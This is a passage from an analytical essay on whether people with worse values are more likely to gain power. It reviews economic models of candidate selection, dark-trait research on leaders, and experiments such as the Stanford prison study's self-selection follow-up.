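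Stricter enforcement does not make the best possible pair of candidates govern any better either. A governor's behaviour depends on the total discomfort of selling out, whether it comes from conscience or the law. A fairly honest person under lax enforcement therefore acts like a less honest person under strict enforcement, and finds office equally attractive. For every pair willing to run under strict enforcement, there is an equally good pair willing to run under lax enforcement. The direct benefit of enforcement disappears because enforcement changes who is willing to run.

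The conclusion reverses when campaigns are cheap. In the example with a campaign cost of 0.01, the same penalty cuts the number of candidates from about 73 to about 60 and raises average quality from 1.43 to 1.46. It hurts Scoundrels more than Sell-Outs, because Scoundrels give in to the lobby more often. But the share of Sell-Outs still falls slightly, from 57% to 54%, so government improves while the candidates become a little less public-spirited. With other numbers, the share can rise. Pay no longer affects the mix of candidates, since raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 attracts about a hundred more of the same two kinds in the same proportions.

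So the claim that enforcement drives good people out of politics holds only under a certain condition, and in this example the effect is small in both directions. The model also assumes that honest and dishonest people have equally good careers outside politics. Bernheim and Kartik warn that higher pay may attract people who care unusually much about money, who are also the easiest to bribe. Their main model leaves out this risk.

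Their least intuitive result is that background checks do not change the set of possible equilibria if voters learn something about candidates but never enough to rule out any type of character. They suggest that this may help explain a finding by Matthieu Chemin. After a 2003 court ruling made Indian candidates disclose their criminal records, he saw no increase in bribe-taking when voters elected politicians with such records. Their result assumes that candidates know one another's characters perfectly and that enough people of every character are available with each kind of record, and the model does not cover voters who can confidently tell a Saint from a Scoundrel.

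In Caselli and Morelli's *Bad Politicians* (2001), voters can tell good candidates from bad ones but still get bad government, because the good candidates don't run. Suppose private life is worth 100 to an honest lawyer, office is worth 120, and a campaign costs 15. She runs only if her chance of winning is at least 75%. A dishonest colleague who expects another 60 in bribes needs only a 19% chance. If the reward for office is too low, voters have only bad candidates to choose from. Higher rewards therefore improve honesty and competence, at least when each is considered separately. The rewards also depend on who already holds office, since being a politician is less pleasant when the public thinks politicians are crooks. Two otherwise identical countries can thus end up in different equilibria, one with good politicians and one with bad, and bad incumbents can deliberately keep the rewards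 low to discourage better challengers.

The two models reach different conclusions about pay partly because they make different assumptions about what honest people want. In *Bad Politicians*, there are so many politicians that an honest person cannot improve government by replacing a dishonest one, so the rewards of the job have to attract honest people. In *Candidates, Character, and Corruption*, there is a single governor, and the chance to replace a bad one is a large part of why a public-spirited person runs. The second assumption seems more realistic for a president, and the first for a backbencher in a large parliament. The fewer people who share power, the more the prospect of keeping someone worse out of office should motivate altruists, as Plato thought it did.

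### When fighting dirty does not pay

In Bernheim and Kartik's model, a lottery decides the winner. But people inside a party or company compete for promotion, and some compete unfairly. Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, asked how likely an ethical person is to rise among unethical peers. In the model, four players compete in a two-round tournament. Two are hawks, who are willing to sabotage rivals, and two are doves, who are not.

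A dove can beat a hawk, even though the hawk can do everything the dove can and can also use sabotage. Players decide how hard to fight in the first round by looking ahead to the final. A final between two hawks uses up more resources than one between two doves, because hawks invest in sabotage as well as effort, and the sabotage largely cancels out. If a place in the final is worth more to a dove than to a hawk, the dove fights harder to get there and may knock out the hawk he meets on the way.

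In an illustration with invented figures, the prize is worth 100 and each first-round match pairs a hawk with a dove. Two doves in the final would each win half the time and spend 25 on effort, so reaching that final is worth 25 to each. Two hawks would also each win half the time and spend 25 on effort, but they would spend another 15 on sabotage, which leaves each with 10. In a mixed final, the hawk wins 55% of the time and spends 33, which leaves 22. The dove works harder to make up for the sabotage and spends 30, which leaves 15.

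Suppose also that nobody sabotages in the first round and that a player's chance of winning a first-round match is proportional to his effort. In equilibrium, his chance is then proportional to what a place in the final is worth to him. That value depends on whom he expects to meet in the final, which depends on the chances in the other match. If we solve for both matches together, we find that a dove wins his first match 55% of the time and that a dove wins the tournament 53% of the time, even though hawks win most finals against doves.

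The advantage is fragile. If the hawk wins 65% of mixed finals instead of 55%, with the same spending, the chance that a dove wins the tournament drops to 34%. The doves also depend on each other, because a single dove among three hawks cannot reach a low-spending final against another dove.

Klunover proves that doves are more likely to win if the players are equally able, the prize is large enough, and the equilibrium is an interior one, in which players choose levels of effort and sabotage above zero. The advantage can be small. With the first set of invented figures, it is 53% to 47%. Even so, this contradicts the common belief that a ruthless contest must produce a ruthless winner. The journal version, *When sabotage fails* (Klunover, 2021), likewise says that doves are more likely to win only "under certain conditions".

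Equal ability is the condition least likely to hold in practice. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, finds that contestants aim their sabotage at the strongest rival. This evens out everyone's chances of promotion, and the ablest people may decide not to compete. A very talented dove would attract most of the sabotage and be unable to sabotage rivals in return.

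Ability can also determine who sabotages others. In *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (2005), contestants can damage someone they may have to face in a later round. With one mix of abilities, only the most able contestant does so, while with another nobody does. An observer who judged character by conduct would consider only the most able contestant in the first case unscrupulous, although the model assumes no differences in scruples.

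### How much power the winner should get

Grunewald, Hansen and Pönitzsch (2015), in *Political Selection and the Concentration of Political Power*, treat the set of candidates as fixed and vary how much power the winner gets. The two candidates differ in motive and in ability, defined as the chance that a candidate's reform would succeed. Egoistic candidates value power for its own sake, while public-spirited ones care only about how their policies turn out for voters. Each candidate proposes either a reform or the status quo and must keep to that proposal if elected.

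Suppose a full reform brings voters a benefit of 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and does them 0.6 of harm either way. If a candidate's ability is the chance that his reform succeeds, only a candidate with an ability above 0.6 should propose one. Voters can see the proposals but not the abilities. Because able candidates propose reforms, voters take a proposal as a sign of ability and prefer the candidate who makes one. An egoist with an ability of 0.5 expects his reform to do more harm than good, but he proposes it anyway because he knows that offering the status quo loses elections.

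How far down the ability scale this imitation goes depends on the winner's share of power, ρ, which runs from one half (an equal split between winner and loser) to 1 (winner takes all). Let θ be the value that an egoist places on having all the power. The least able egoist who still proposes a reform has ability α, where:

(ρ − ½) × θ = [½ + K × (ρ − ½)] × (0.6 − α)

The left side is the extra power he can expect from proposing a reform, times what power is worth to him. On the right, K is the share of candidates who propose the status quo, and the expression in square brackets is the share of power a reformer can expect. The right side is therefore his expected regret at carrying out a reform he is not good enough to manage. When ρ is one half, the left side is zero and nobody imitates. As ρ rises, winning matters more, so less able egoists also imitate.

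Concentrating power therefore makes it harder for voters to tell good candidates from bad ones. But as long as proposals carry some information, the winner is better on average than the loser, so giving the winner more of the power helps. The best ρ balances these two effects.

The table shows the model's solutions for a population in which ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and half of the candidates are egoists. Welfare is the voters' expected gain from reform. With an equal split of power, it is 0.080 in every row.

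| Value egoists place on full power (θ) | Least able egoist who proposes reform if winner takes all | Welfare if winner takes all | Best share for the winner | Welfare at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.105 | 100% | 0.105 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.090 | 81% | 0.093 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.046 | 63% | 0.086 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.000 | 54% | 0.082 |

If egoists want power only moderately, voters do best by giving the winner all of it. As egoists want power more, the best share for the winner falls quickly towards an even split. Grunewald and colleagues prove that this holds for a wide class of ability distributions, and that the best share also falls as egoists become more common. When candidates' interests differ more from the voters', the average reform they propose is worse, so voters gain less from giving the winner extra power. Each further increase in the stakes also attracts imitators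 whose reforms do more damage.

Concentration also worsens the winner's values. Egoists make up half the candidates in the table, and they win half the elections when power is split equally. When the winner takes all, egoists win about 55% of elections at θ = 0.3 and 61% at θ = 0.6. This selection by contest happens even though voters would prefer the public-spirited candidate if they could recognise one. The winner's ability can improve, however, because the egoists who start to imitate may be more able than the average candidate.

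The egoists in this model are fairly harmless. They like power, but they also want their policies to succeed, and they propose a bad reform only in order to win. Concentrating power in someone who wanted to use it to loot the treasury or persecute a minority would cause much greater harm than any in the table.

### A check against eighteen countries

Grunewald and colleagues also compared their prediction with data from 18 established democracies. They measured power concentration with political scientist Arend Lijphart's index of how easily a single party can take complete control of the government, based on the years 1945 to 1996. They measured the conflict of interest with a 2004 survey that asked whether most politicians are in politics only for personal gain. They used growth in income per head from 2005 to 2013 as a stand-in for welfare, controlling for earlier growth and income in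 2004.

Concentration alone had no clear relationship with growth, but the relationship varied with distrust of politicians. Moving from the least to the most concentrated system was associated with annual growth 4.2 percentage points higher in the country that trusted its politicians most, and 5.3 points lower in the country that trusted them least. The interaction between concentration and distrust had a coefficient of −9.5, with a standard error of 3.6.

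Both estimates have the direction the model predicts, but their sizes are hard to believe. Growth in the fastest- and slowest-growing countries in the sample differed by only about three points, so both estimates exceed any difference in the data. The regression fits six coefficients to 18 observations, from a period that includes the financial crisis. The result holds when Ireland, Spain and Portugal are left out, and with several other measures of concentration and trust. It loses statistical significance if the type of electoral system replaces Lijphart's index, or if confidence in parties from the World Values Survey (available for only ten of the countries) replaces the question about personal gain. The survey question measures what people think of politicians, and people can become cynical for reasons that have little to do with politicians' motives. Grunewald and colleagues call the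 evidence "only suggestive", and it may be weaker than that.

### Power taken without an election

All of these models except the tournament rely on voters, but a person who seizes power doesn't need voters. Some of the results apply to seizures of power better than others do.

The U-shaped incentive should also exist for coups, because it comes from comparing one's own rule with somebody else's. A coup appeals both to an officer who wants the palace and the gold reserves and to one who is convinced that the present ruler, or the next plotter, will ruin the country. But plotters risk their lives, so the result for cheap campaigns does not apply. There should be few plotters, and they need not all be dishonest. The assumption that everyone has an equal chance of winning is also much less plausible for coups. If ruthless plotters succeed more often, the contest adds a bias toward ruthless rulers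 that Bernheim and Kartik deliberately left out.

In *Bad Politicians*, voters' preference for good candidates partly offsets the advantage that dishonest people have in seeking office, but nothing offsets it when there are no voters. The paper's argument about incumbents easily extends to unelected rulers, since a ruler who can set the rewards for his successors can also make sure that no decent person wants to work for him.

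Klunover's tournament doesn't involve voters, so it may be the best of these models for a struggle within a junta or a palace. But it assumes that a hawk gives something up when he sabotages a dove, and that the dove can respond by working harder. Hawks who can have their opponents shot win nearly all the finals between a hawk and a dove. In the invented example above, the doves' advantage quickly disappears once hawks win even two thirds of those finals.

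The argument about concentration changes the most when someone seizes power instead of winning an election. He may still need to impress soldiers and officials, and the bigger the prize, the more reason he has to pretend to be competent and public-spirited. So the harm from concentration remains, but the benefit disappears, because it came from giving more power to the candidate voters had picked as the better of two. Grunewald and colleagues note that choosing the decision-maker at random gives voters the same welfare as an election that splits power equally, which is 0.080 in the table. That is better than a winner-takes-all election among egoists with θ at 0.6. But this result doesn't cover coups, which don't select leaders at random.

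Voters can also correct their mistakes. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models a long series of elections in which voters see only noisy evidence of how hard the incumbent works, and can replace him with a random newcomer. Some politicians always work hard, while opportunists work hard only if it helps them stay in office. In every equilibrium, voters eventually remove every opportunist.

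What happens next depends on how strong politicians' incentives to work are. If performance is a reliable guide to effort and politicians care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. For example, if performance correctly indicates effort 80% of the time and the effort of working cancels out half the benefit of holding office, this equilibrium requires politicians to value next term at least 71% as much as this one. But under the same conditions there are also equilibria in which voters keep replacing politicians for ever, including good ones, and some of the newcomers shirk. If incentives are too weak to make opportunists work all the time, opportunists reveal themselves, and voters always end up with a good politician whom they keep.

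This works only if the pool of newcomers contains some good politicians and voters can replace the incumbent. A seizure of power can remove both conditions. If incentives are weak and none of the newcomers are good, lasting good behaviour is impossible. Kartik and colleagues cite a standard model of a firm that its customers cannot replace, in which no equilibrium guarantees lasting effort, even if the firm may be good. A ruler whom nobody can remove is in the same position, so a mistake in the original selection is permanent.

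## Personality and honesty measurements of leaders and of people who want to lead

Psychologists have tried to measure the character of candidates for office, mostly with questionnaires about "dark traits". The "dark triad" consists of narcissism (self-importance combined with a sense of entitlement), Machiavellianism (a readiness to use other people for one's own ends) and psychopathy (callousness, usually together with impulsiveness). Some researchers add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others, so some questionnaires measure only what the traits have in common, which is roughly a willingness to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense.

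High scores on dark traits are only indirect evidence of bad values, since a vain mayor may still care a great deal about her town. Some studies test whether people with dark traits want power, others whether they get it, and others whether they do well once they have it. The findings differ across these questions, and people often cite a finding about one as if it were about another.

### Who wants power

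Surveys of the public link dark traits with political ambition. Peterson and Palmer (2019), in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism had more ambition to hold office, thought they would enjoy campaigning more, and were more confident of winning. People who scored higher on narcissism were more likely to feel qualified for office and to have thought about running, but they were less interested in the work of a campaign. If candidates have to do much of that work themselves, many narcissists may drop out before the election.

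Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers studied the same traits in *The Power of the Dark Side* (2017). The paper is about ambition, but later writers have cited it as evidence that Machiavellianism and narcissism help people succeed in politics. A trait can make someone want power without helping them get it, as Stavrova and colleagues found with cynical people.

Workplace research offers similar evidence. In a survey of 151 American adults, O'Reilly and Pfeffer (2021) found that narcissists reported more self-interested office politics. Each standard deviation increase in narcissism was associated with a 0.17 standard deviation increase in these reports. However, narcissists may exaggerate their influence. *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace*, in its review of earlier research, describes Machiavellians as preferring jobs with a lot of autonomy and little oversight. If so, self-selection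 would be strongest in the positions with the fewest checks, where it could do the most harm.

In *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?*, Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) surveyed candidates in six German state elections, rather than people who were only thinking about running. They approached 3,842 people and got 1,632 usable replies, a very good response for politicians. The candidates rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5, including "I want my rivals to fail" and "People who mess with me always regret it". Their average was 2.50, somewhat below the midpoint of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.70.

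That average is 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than in a sample of German students, and Maier and colleagues conclude that candidates score clearly higher than ordinary citizens. A gap of that size would be large, between 0.7 and 1 standard deviation. But the students had filled in longer questionnaires with largely different statements. One of the six statements for politicians was that there are things one should hide to preserve one's reputation, and plenty of decent people would agree with that. Far fewer would agree that they would like to make some people suffer, a statement from one of the longer questionnaires. A scale with more statements of the first kind will produce higher averages in any group. Testing whether candidates differ from voters would require giving both groups the same six statements, and Maier and colleagues themselves call for a representative survey of the electorate.

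### Who gets it

The best study of who gets power found that disagreeable people gain no more and no less of it than anyone else. Disagreeable people here are those who tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, used personality tests that American students had taken at university, and asked the same people about their jobs some 14 years later. Because the students took the tests before their careers began, the power they later gained could not have affected their scores.

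In the first of the two samples, 457 people rated their influence over decisions and their control over subordinates, and gave their level in their organisation's hierarchy. Extraversion at university predicted power, with a standardised coefficient of 0.25. The coefficient for disagreeableness was 0.045 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). In the second sample, of 214 people, 540 co-workers also rated the participants' power. The coefficients were 0.24 for extraversion and 0.02 for disagreeableness (interval −0.12 to 0.15).

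Anderson and colleagues also looked for exceptions. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones. The result was the same for men and women, and in large and small organisations. In the first sample, disagreeable people did slightly better in organisations with a harsh, suspicious culture, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it was even smaller in the second sample.

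The co-workers' ratings help explain why disagreeableness made no difference. People who intimidated others had somewhat more power (a correlation of 0.21), but so did people who helped others and cared about their well-being (0.36). Those who had been disagreeable as students intimidated others more and helped them less, and the effects on their power roughly cancel out. Anderson and colleagues estimate that, for each standard deviation of disagreeableness, the intimidation raised power by 0.11 standard deviations and the lack of generosity lowered it by 0.16.

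This explanation depends on people needing their colleagues' goodwill, so a disagreeable person may do better where relationships matter less. *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB through LMX*, a comparison of managers with other employees, suggests in its review of the literature that people with psychopathic traits may thrive in jobs that involve tasks more than people. Cameron Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly concern elections, but that disagreeable politicians might also have trouble keeping the alliances they need.

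Because the study followed people from before they had sought any power, its result combines the effects of who seeks power and who gets it. Disagreeable people may try harder for promotion but fail more often. The combined effect is still the relevant one for predicting the character of those who end up in charge.

Other research finds small positive relationships between particular dark traits and leadership. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and leadership emergence, which means holding a leading role or being seen by others as the leader. In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and leadership emergence. They concluded that extraversion explains this correlation, because narcissists tend to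 be outgoing and groups tend to treat outgoing people as leaders.

Even if narcissists rise because they are outgoing, they will still be more common at the top than at the bottom. Extraversion is not a moral failing, and it also predicted power in Anderson's samples. An organisation that wanted to change how it promotes people could use this explanation by paying less attention to who talks most in meetings.

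Leckelt and colleagues (2019) measured the charming and hostile sides of narcissism separately in a representative sample of 1,526 German adults. Those who scored higher on narcissistic admiration (seeking to impress people) were more likely to be supervising others two years later, with a coefficient of 0.13. Narcissistic rivalry (putting other people down) did not predict supervising others, which fits Anderson's finding that hostility brings no net advantage. But participants themselves reported whether they supervised anyone, and narcissistic people may overstate their role.

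In the German elections, winning candidates scored slightly lower on dark traits than losing ones. The difference was 0.13 points on the five-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, after adjustment for age, sex, incumbency and political position. It almost disappeared when Maier and colleagues also adjusted for general personality traits, and they report no difference between winners and losers. But two of those traits, honesty–humility and agreeableness, overlap heavily with what the dark scale measures, so adjusting for them removes part of what is being compared. The estimate without that adjustment is more relevant here, and it suggests that voters and parties mildly favoured candidates with weaker dark traits.

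Even so, this evidence is weak. The candidates filled in the survey after the election, when losers may have felt more bitter about their rivals. Nearly two in five respondents stood for small parties outside parliament, so many of the losers never had a chance of winning. Sitting members were also less likely to reply than other candidates.

### One in 25 bosses

The best-known number comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare. They assessed 203 American managers and professionals with the Psychopathy Checklist, which Hare had developed for prisoners. Eight people, or 3.9%, reached the usual threshold for psychopathy. Newspapers and popular books turned this into the claim that one boss in 25 is a psychopath.

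The study cannot support that claim. The companies had picked these people for management training, so they were not a random sample of bosses, and many were not yet senior. Even if the sample had been random, eight cases out of 203 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 8%.

People also use the figure to argue that psychopaths are many times more common among bosses than in the general population, but that comparison depends just as much on the rate in the population. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults and estimated that 1.2% of the general population count as psychopaths on the same checklist (confidence interval 0% to 3.7%). Using both central estimates, psychopaths would be about three times as common among the managers. At the top of the interval, the difference nearly vanishes. A writer who chooses a lower rate for the public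 can easily get a ratio of 20.

An article in The Psychologist says people use the word "psychopath" too freely, partly because of popular books such as Babiak and Hare's *Snakes in Suits*. Estimates also depend on the test used. When Sanz-García and colleagues included every instrument, most of which rely on self-reports, the estimated rate of psychopathy in the general population rose from 1.2% to 4.5%. The rate was 12.9% in samples of managers, executives and some other occupations, but these included advertising and procurement, so it is not an estimate for bosses alone.

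### Sweden's able politicians

None of these studies measures ability well. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) has far better data on ability than any study has on character. The researchers linked everyone who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, over 200,000 people, to official records on the whole population. These records included earnings, which the researchers used to estimate how much a person could earn given factors such as their age and education. For men born between 1951 and 1980, the records also included results from the military's tests of intelligence and leadership potential.

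On every measure, politicians were more able than the people they represented. The gap widened at each step from losing candidates to council members, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament scored about as well as people in elite professions. This contradicts the prediction from economic models, including Caselli and Morelli's, that able people stay out of politics because they have more to lose by leaving their careers.

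Family privilege does not explain the result. The politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, who had grown up in the same homes, and their parents' incomes and occupations closely matched those of the Swedish population as a whole.

The study measures competence, not goodness, and Dal Bó and colleagues do not claim otherwise. A high score on a military leadership test shows that an officer thought a young man could command a platoon, and a cruel man may command one very well. The finding is still relevant to values, because any gap in values should be smaller when ability plays a larger part in deciding who gets power.

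Sweden may also be an unusually favourable case, because someone who wants money or dominance has little reason to run for council there. Most council members are "leisure politicians" who keep their ordinary jobs and are paid only for the time they spend in meetings. Candidates spend almost nothing on their campaigns, and earlier research found no indirect financial gain from winning a seat.

### Who does well with it

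Dark traits seem to help people become leaders more than they help them lead. Landay and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between psychopathic tendencies and effectiveness as a leader. Grijalva and colleagues found no overall relationship between narcissism and effectiveness as rated by supervisors, peers or subordinates, though narcissistic leaders rated themselves as more effective. They also found some evidence that moderately narcissistic leaders were the most effective.

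In Babiak's study, managers with more psychopathic traits got better ratings from their companies for charisma, communication and strategic thinking, but worse ones for teamwork, management skills and accomplishments. This shows how an organisation might promote the wrong people, since a board that appoints a chief executive after two interviews mainly sees the first three qualities.

Effectiveness is a poor guide to whether a leader does good. Psychologists usually measure it by asking colleagues, who may be very satisfied with a boss who cheats customers. Ratings of presidential greatness have a similar problem. Watts and colleagues (2013) found that American presidents whom experts rated as more grandiose also tended to get higher ratings for greatness, but a president can earn a reputation for greatness by winning a war he didn't need to fight.

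The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports a study in which researchers linked expert profiles of more than 90 prominent politicians to the attitudes of voters in 40 national elections. The researchers concluded that politicians with dark traits contribute to affective polarisation, or dislike between supporters of different parties. If so, such politicians do harm, but the finding is not evidence of how common they are. Polarisation may also partly explain their success, because a bitterly divided electorate may reward aggressive candidates.

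### A coin flip for Spanish mayors

A dishonest person can lie on a questionnaire, so some researchers test honesty directly, for example with dice games for would-be officials. Janezic and Gallego tested people already in office. At the start of a survey, they asked 816 Spanish mayors how interested they were in a detailed report on the results. At the end, the mayors had to flip a coin in private to find out whether they would receive the report.

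Researchers can't tell from this whether a particular mayor lied, but they can estimate how many did. If everyone is honest, about half will report heads. Suppose that 70% do. Then about 20% of all the mayors must have got tails and said heads. Only about half of the mayors who were willing to lie would have got tails, so in this example about 40% of all the mayors were willing to lie.

Janezic and Gallego found that a large share of the mayors had lied. Women and men were equally likely to lie, but members of the two biggest parties lied significantly more than other mayors. A single survey cannot show whether large parties attract or select people who are more willing to lie, or whether belonging to a large party makes people more willing to lie.

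Janezic and Gallego also found that mayors who told the truth were less likely to be re-elected, and suggested that dishonesty might help politicians to survive. The evidence for this is weak. Across 758 mayors, those who reported heads were 8 percentage points more likely to win another term, with a standard error of 4 points. But this comparison counts mayors who retired as not re-elected. Among the 627 who ran again, the difference was 6 points, also with a standard error of 4, which is not statistically significant. They report a significant result for this smaller group only in a model that allows the effect of reporting heads to vary with how close the last election was. The main coefficient in such a model measures the effect for mayors whose winning margin was zero, rather than the average effect.

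This doesn't show that honesty and re-election are unrelated. Given the standard error, the 6-point difference is compatible with anything from a 2-point disadvantage for mayors who reported heads to a 14-point advantage. The comparison also understates any real difference between dishonest and honest mayors, because many honest mayors reported heads too. In the example with 70% heads, only four in seven of those who reported heads were willing to lie, so a 6-point gap between those who reported heads and those who reported tails would mean a gap of about 10 points between dishonest and honest mayors.

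The reward may also explain some of the link between lying and re-election. A mayor who plans to run again has more use for a report on mayors' opinions than one who is about to retire, and therefore more reason to lie to get it. The lie about the coin is also very small and does little or no harm.

*Cheating at the Top* compares position and personality as possible sources of dishonesty in powerful people. It concludes that trait dominance, the habit of taking charge with or without formal authority, explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. This favours selection over corruption as an explanation, at least for cheating.

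### Why dark traits could matter even without a correlation

Dark traits among the powerful could be a concern even if powerful people are no worse than average. If a small share of the population would do terrible things with unchecked power, choosing rulers at random would be dangerous. Any tendency for such people to seek power or to succeed in getting it would add to that danger.

The share of people with strong dark traits could be a few per cent. Trull and colleagues (2010) estimated that 6.2% of American adults had narcissistic personality disorder, counting people only if at least one symptom caused problems in daily life. Among people who take a dark-trait questionnaire online, about 3% score 4 or more out of 5. In a dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them,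 and more than a fifth said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked received two.

Suppose 3% of people are dangerous in this sense. A single ruler chosen at random has a 3% chance of being dangerous, but a randomly chosen group of 25 has a 53% chance of including at least one dangerous person. If dangerous people have twice the odds of reaching power, the group's chance rises to 78%. How bad this is depends on whether one member can act without the others.

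Others may fail to keep people with dark traits out of power because they don't notice those traits. Szabó and colleagues (2023) asked 91 German and Hungarian leaders and 264 of their subordinates to rate the leaders' dark traits, and for psychopathy the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.26. Narcissists often make an excellent first impression. People with dark traits can also have sincere moral convictions, which makes the traits harder to recognise. Stalin, for example, risked prison and exile for communism long before it could have brought him any power.

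The low agreement between leaders' own answers and their subordinates' means that at least one of the two is a poor measure, which also weakens the evidence on how common dark traits are. The figures depend heavily on definitions too. Winsper and colleagues (2020) put narcissistic personality disorder at 1.9% across many countries, and when they used Trull's data, they required more of the symptoms to cause distress or impairment. Someone who agrees with a lurid statement about hell may also be thinking of one particular person, such as an ex-husband, and might never hurt anyone.

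People with strong psychopathic traits also tend to ruin their own careers, and are more likely to end up in prison, in psychiatric hospitals or on the streets. The people to worry about are callous but self-controlled, and clinical studies are likely to miss them because they rarely seek treatment or get arrested. So we should expect bad rulers fairly often, though the argument doesn't establish a rate. It is most convincing as a reason not to give anyone unchecked power.

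### What the measured correlations imply

Anderson's two samples give the best-supported estimate of the correlation between character and power. Their precision-weighted average coefficient for disagreeableness is 0.037, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. If disagreeableness stands in for worse values, r in the selection formula is about −0.04. The coefficients hold extraversion constant, while the formula uses simple correlations, but the difference should be small. The table compares this estimate with Grijalva's figure for narcissism. Its last two columns give the winners' average values in standard deviations from the population mean.

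| Source of the correlation | r | Top 1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, favourable end of the interval | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Anderson, best estimate | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Anderson, unfavourable end of the interval | −0.11 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Grijalva, if narcissism stood in for worse values | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.79 |

The best estimate is that the most powerful 1% of people are a tenth of a standard deviation worse than average, a difference too small to notice. The share of very bad people, those more than two standard deviations below the population mean, is 2.3% in the population, 2.9% in the top 1%, and 3.5% in the most powerful one in a million. At the unfavourable end of the interval, the shares in those two powerful groups are 4.4% and 7.3%.

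The true correlation could well be stronger. With the earlier correction for a questionnaire that correlates with values at only 0.5, every Anderson figure in the table doubles, and the best estimate for the one-in-a-million group becomes about 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. The German candidates suggest an even stronger correlation. Nearly 4,000 candidates ran in states with roughly 20 million adults, or about one in 5,000, so a real gap of 0.7 to 1 standard deviation would imply an r of around −0.2 or a little stronger. But that gap comes from two different questionnaires, and Anderson's estimate should get much more weight.

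The larger problem is that the people in these samples differ greatly from heads of state. Anderson's participants were graduates of selective American universities, about 38 years old on average, and most of the powerful ones were presumably managers of some kind. Applying their correlation to one person in a million assumes that the relationship is the same at every level of power. Good colleagues and working courts constrain a manager, and a manager who bullies too many people can lose the job. The same traits may help more in a revolution or a collapsing state, where rivals cannot rely on rules for protection, and a study of office workers could not detect that difference.

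There are few measurements of any kind for people at the very top, and nearly all come from experts who have never met them. *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (2019) uses expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 national elections to test whether personality affects results. Researchers can collect such ratings even when politicians are unwilling to fill in questionnaires, but the experts base them on news coverage and campaigns. A candidate who runs a vicious campaign on strategists' advice will look like a vicious person. Experts may also give harsher ratings to politicians they disagree with.

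Maier and colleagues cite ratings of this kind for 49 top candidates in 22 countries, who averaged 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. They describe their own German candidates, who averaged 2.50, as somewhat lower, but the Germans rated themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. On that scale, the top candidates would average 3.6, more than a full point higher. The gap might mean that national leaders are far worse than people who run for a state parliament, but it might equally mean that politicians rate themselves more kindly than experts do. Nobody has yet had the same people rated both ways.

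## Experiments on who chooses power and on what power does to them

In an experiment, unlike a questionnaire, the researcher can decide who gets power. Suppose 300 people play a game in which leaders divide money among their groups. The researcher lets 100 people, picked at random, choose whether to lead, and tosses a coin to make each of the other 200 a leader or a follower. Afterwards everyone privately decides how much of a sum of money to give to charity. Say the assigned followers give 40%, the assigned leaders 35%, and the people who chose to lead 25%. The first two groups differ only by chance assignment, so having power lowered giving by 5 percentage points. The further 10-point drop among volunteers comes from the kind of person who volunteers, unless power also affects volunteers more than it affects assigned leaders. Testing everyone's generosity before anyone has a role would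 settle that.

None of the experiments below has all of these parts. Most study either who volunteers for a role or what the role does to people, so comparing the two effects means comparing separate studies.

### Who answers an advertisement for prison life

In 1971 psychologists at Stanford University advertised for male students to take part in "a psychological study of prison life". They picked 24 of the 75 who replied and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Some of the guards became so abusive that the psychologists ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. The Stanford Prison Experiment became the standard demonstration that a role can make good people cruel. Because the roles were assigned at random, only chance could have made the guards crueller than the prisoners to begin with. But random assignment can't show how the 24 men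 differed from the students who saw the advertisement and didn't reply.

*Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, a manuscript by Carnahan and McFarland published in 2007 as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, tested who answers such an advertisement. They placed almost the same text in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering $70 a day, the original $15 adjusted for inflation. In other student newspapers there, they ran the advertisement without the words "of prison life". As at Stanford, they rejected applicants with a history of mental illness, crime or repeated antisocial behaviour. That left 61 applicants for the plain study and 30 for the prison study, although the prison advertisement had run for longer and in two extra newspapers. The applicants filled in seven questionnaires before learning that there would be no prison.

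The prison applicants looked worse on all seven. Their test statistics and sample sizes imply roughly these gaps:

| Trait | Prison applicants compared with the others, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Aggression | +0.9 |
| Social dominance (approving of some groups dominating others) | +0.7 |
| Narcissism | +0.7 |
| Machiavellianism | +0.6 |
| Empathy | −0.4 |
| Altruism | −0.4 |
| Authoritarianism | +0.4 |

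These are big differences for three words in a newspaper to produce. The last three are less certain, because they are statistically significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The groups also overlapped considerably. Using all seven scores, Carnahan and McFarland could tell which study a man had applied for 80% of the time, but always guessing the plain study would have been right 67% of the time.

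The prison applicants may only have been trying to look tough enough for the job. To check, Carnahan and McFarland asked 149 other students to answer as if they were applying to one study or the other, and the two groups did not differ on any scale. This makes that explanation less likely, though the pretend applicants were not competing for a real place in a study.

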